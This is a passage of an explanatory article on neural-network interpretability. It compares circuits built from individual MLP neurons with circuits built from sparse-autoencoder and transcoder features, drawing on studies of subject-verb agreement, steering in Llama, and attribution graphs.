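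Attribution still works in this example. On a green input, neuron 1 contributes 0.25 to the green reading and neuron 2 contributes 0.75, and turning off either neuron lowers the reading by exactly its contribution. But it would be wrong to interpret the 0.75 as the contribution of a "green neuron", because neuron 2 is just as active (with the opposite sign) for blue.

The scheme depends on sparsity, meaning that few concepts are present at once. Equal amounts of all three colours cancel to (0, 0), the same as black. But if at most two colours are present, the activations determine the mixture.

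*Toy Models of Superposition* describes small networks that learned such arrangements in training, including triangles, but calls it very unclear what carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either, because rotation alone can produce them, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two concepts have the patterns (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), both neurons respond to both concepts, yet the patterns are at right angles and so don't interfere.

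### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If concepts are patterns across neurons, one can try to learn the patterns and use them as the units of explanation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a list of activations z as a sum of a few patterns:

z = Σᵢ fᵢ vᵢ + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a fixed pattern, which I'll call a learned feature to distinguish it from an input feature. Its coefficient fᵢ depends on the input and is usually zero. The constant b is a bias, and ε is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. Training minimises the size of ε while either penalising large coefficients or allowing only the k largest to be nonzero (a TopK SAE). There are usually many more learned features than activations. For the three colours, an ideal SAE would have one learned feature per colour.

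A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It therefore imitates the MLP's computation, whereas an SAE describes activations at one point.

Learned features can replace neurons at a cut. The upper network then takes the coefficients fᵢ and the error ε as inputs, and every attribution method works as before. Turning off a learned feature means setting its coefficient to zero, which subtracts its pattern from the activations.

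### Fewer than 100 units against 1,500

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, compared the two kinds of unit on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They scored units with integrated gradients, kept the highest-scoring ones as a circuit and set all the others to their averages. To measure how much of the behaviour a circuit C preserves, they used

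faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the model's average preference for one verb form over the other, M is the whole model and ∅ means that every unit is at its average. If the preference is 4 in the whole model, 0 with everything ablated and 3 with only the circuit on, faithfulness is 0.75.

Fewer than 100 learned features and error terms preserved most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to preserve half. Turning off a few of the feature circuit's units eliminated the behaviour, while eliminating it by turning off neurons required hundreds.

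The counts somewhat favor the learned features, because an error term counts as one unit although it is a whole vector. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that comparing an error term with a neuron is unfair. Without the residual stream's error terms, the feature circuits worked much worse.

To test usefulness, they also trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it could rely on gender instead of profession. A person then examined the 67 units in the classifier's circuit and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent, and the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 per cent, close to chance.

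They gave up on doing the same with neurons because essentially none were interpretable. Even when they used the balanced labels to choose 55 neurons, accuracy on profession reached only 75.5 per cent.

But Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single coordinate of the model's internal vectors, including MLP outputs, attention layer outputs, and the residual stream. Most of those coordinates have no nonlinearity of their own.

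### Counting the neurons inside the MLP

In January 2026 Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B using the activations inside the MLP, before the output weights mix them. Each layer has 14,336 of these activations and 4,096 output coordinates. A single active neuron usually contributes to nearly every output coordinate, so removing its contribution takes one ablation inside the MLP but thousands at the output.

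When both were scored with integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the MLP's nonlinearity acts on each activation separately, which favours computation that lines up with individual neurons. Nothing similar favours alignment with the output coordinates.

That closed most of the gap with SAEs. Changing the attribution method to RelP closed the rest. RelP scores every neuron as follows:

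1. Run the model normally on the sentence.
2. Compute gradients backwards, holding the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation steps constant. Treat the smooth function in each MLP, which multiplies a number by a factor between 0 and 1, as if that factor were constant too.
3. Where the MLP multiplies its two weighted sums together, halve the gradient.
4. Multiply each neuron's gradient by the difference between its activation on this sentence and on a paired sentence with a subject of the other number.

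The halving prevents double counting. In 2 × 3 = 6, gradient times value credits each factor with 6, for a total of 12. Halving each credit to 3 makes them add up to the product, so the scores satisfy completeness without an integral. RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten in this experiment. RelP's gradients differ from the model's true gradients, but the ablations that test the resulting circuits run on the unmodified model.

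Arora and colleagues used the same tests as Marks and colleagues to compare circuits of increasing size for each kind of unit. MLP neurons and SAE features needed circuits of about the same size to get similar results. Arora and colleagues describe the circuit that controls subject-verb agreement as roughly 100 neurons, though near-perfect results take the 200 or so mentioned earlier, out of about 459,000 neurons at each word position.

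The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Marks and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-70M | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Units counted as neurons | Coordinates of outputs and the residual stream | Activations inside the MLP |
| Scoring method | Integrated gradients | RelP |
| Learned features per coordinate | 64 | 8 |
| Neurons needed | About 1,500 for half the behaviour | About 200 for nearly all of it |

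The larger model can't be the whole explanation, because Arora and colleagues also found a large gap between output coordinates and SAE features in Llama, and they removed it by switching to different units and then changing the scoring method. Their SAEs were narrower, which might have put the learned features at a disadvantage, but in Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with about 65,000 features gave circuits no sparser than SAEs with about 16,000.

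A circuit of 200 MLP neurons is only part of the mechanism, because the ablations apply only to the other MLP neurons and attention still carries information from the subject to the verb.

### Steering the capital of Texas

In their second experiment, Arora and colleagues studied what individual neurons do in a chain of reasoning. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The researchers traced the five highest logits back through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found 257 neurons with large attributions. They picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions were meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

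They then steered one group at a time, multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering each group except "state" changed the top answer in a way that fitted the group's label.

This is good evidence that the groups affect the answer in the ways their labels describe. It is weaker evidence about the other 234 neurons, because people chose the 23 for their clear descriptions. They also chose the multiplier for each group, and a multiplier of −4 can push a neuron far outside its normal range. Steering random groups of the same size equally strongly would be a useful control.

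The test on all 50 questions is more demanding. It used only the "say a capital" neuron described earlier, with multipliers from 0 to 2. That neuron is unusual because most single neurons have effects too small to measure reliably.

Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons from the circuits by hand because they were active on every dataset and at many word positions. That is reasonable for finding what is specific to Texas, but the output may still depend on those 12, as it did on the nearly constant neurons that Yavuz found.

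### Transcoder features that are nearly neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many of the features a transcoder learns nearly copy a single neuron. A transcoder can learn any patterns, so such copies should be rare if neurons were the wrong units.

They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A learned feature has one direction that it detects and another that it writes to the output. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if both directions had a similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 to the corresponding directions of a single neuron. A neuron's activation in these models can be positive or negative, and the neuron detects a different direction in each case, so they treated each neuron as two units.

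They examined 13 publicly available transcoders. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, neuron features made up 5.9 per cent of the transcoder's features but 57.9 per cent of its feature activations. In the 27B model the figures were 37.1 and 82.8 per cent. Neuron features were much rarer in early layers.

The share of a transcoder's activations that fall on neuron features depends heavily on training. It was 63.8 per cent in one public transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, but between 13 and 25 per cent in those that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained at a similar depth.

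Their evidence from retraining is stronger. They trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values and looked for learned features that appeared in both. At most of the widths they tested, more than half of these shared features were neuron features. In a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 recurred, close to the 20,480 you get by counting each of the layer's neurons twice.

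The remaining features often stayed near their random starting directions. Shi and colleagues report a similar problem for SAEs. SAEs whose directions barely move from their starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so a good score on these evaluations doesn't show that training has found the concepts the network uses.

Neuron features also accounted for nearly all of the agreement between the transcoder's slopes and the MLP's. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the agreement was about 0.3 overall and about 0.05 for the other features alone. This is a reason to be cautious about gradient-based attribution, since a transcoder can predict an MLP's output well and still be wrong about how the inputs influence it.

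Transcoder features did better than neurons on very specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the feature and the neuron that best detected the phrase, then checked the text that activated each most. That text contained the phrase for 75.6 per cent of the features and almost none of the neurons. In another example, three polysemantic neurons were active when Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", and the transcoder combined small groups of neurons into features specific to red.

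### What happens to the next layer's features

Turning off a learned feature can have abrupt effects that turning off a neuron doesn't. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied TopK sparse autoencoders in small Pythia models. An attribution graph connects learned features in successive layers, and gradients are used to predict how changing a feature in one layer affects a feature in the next.

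Suppose an SAE keeps the two largest of three scores, 5, 3.1 and 3.0, and turning off a feature in the layer below lowers the second score to 2.9. The second feature drops out, so its coefficient goes from 3.1 to 0, and the third enters at 3.0. A standard graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts only that the second coefficient falls by 0.2.

Zeroing one feature changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. In Li's main pair of layers, the standard graph's typical error was 0.739, compared with 1 for predicting no change. Selecting the features again after applying the predicted changes reduced the error to 0.121.

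The new graph predicted the coefficients better than the standard one but predicted the model's output less accurately. On subject-verb agreement, its average error in the logit difference was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When features enter and leave, the SAE's error term also changes and cancels much of the jump. The SAE therefore partly produces the jumps, and holding the error term fixed in a test makes them look like changes in the model.

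The error comes largely from TopK selection. The standard graph's typical error was only 0.075 with a pair of SAEs that keep every positive score. Neurons have no TopK cutoff, though their gradients can still mispredict the effect of a large change.

Li also compared SAEs trained from different random starting values. Mixtures of one SAE's features could reproduce 85 per cent of another's graph, measured by squared strength, but only 47 per cent when restricted to the features the first SAE had selected. Neuron-based explanations don't have this source of variation because a trained network has only one set of neurons.

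### Few neurons for a task, several meanings per neuron

A small neuron circuit can succeed even if its neurons don't each have a single meaning. Suppose the network with three colours only has to tell green from blue, and its output is the green reading minus the blue reading, before negative readings are set to zero. That difference is √3 times the activation of neuron 2, and neuron 1 contributes nothing. A circuit containing only neuron 2 is therefore perfectly faithful for this task, although neuron 2 represents two colours.

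Subject-verb agreement is a choice of this kind, because the output is one verb's logit minus another's. The circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" shows the same pattern. At the last noun, the neuron with the highest attribution has its strongest positive activations on the English pronoun "it" and its strongest negative activations on various Russian nouns and pronouns. This neuron helps choose the verb, but "verb number" would be a poor description of everything it responds to.

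Across 10,000 addition problems, Arora and colleagues found a neuron whose attribution almost perfectly separates sums ending in 1 from all the others. Its automatic description, based on ordinary text, is about the word "and" before lists. The description may be bad, but anyone who saw only the sums would have called the neuron a "last digit is 1" neuron.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this more broadly by measuring how easy it is to distinguish the texts that activate each unit. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features for the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the texts came from a neuron's whole range of activation. A neuron can thus have a clear meaning when it is very active and several meanings at lower levels. Ablating it removes its contribution at every level.

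The case for using neurons is strongest for finding which parts of a network produce a particular output. Neurons need no extra training and leave no error term, and on the tasks tested they give circuits as small as SAEs do. But few important neurons recur across varied examples, so a small circuit for one prompt can still be poor evidence of which neurons matter for another.

The case for learned features is stronger when someone needs a unit with a narrow meaning, as in the biographies experiment. None of the work described here repeats that experiment with neurons from inside the MLP, so it doesn't show whether a person could have made the same edit with them.
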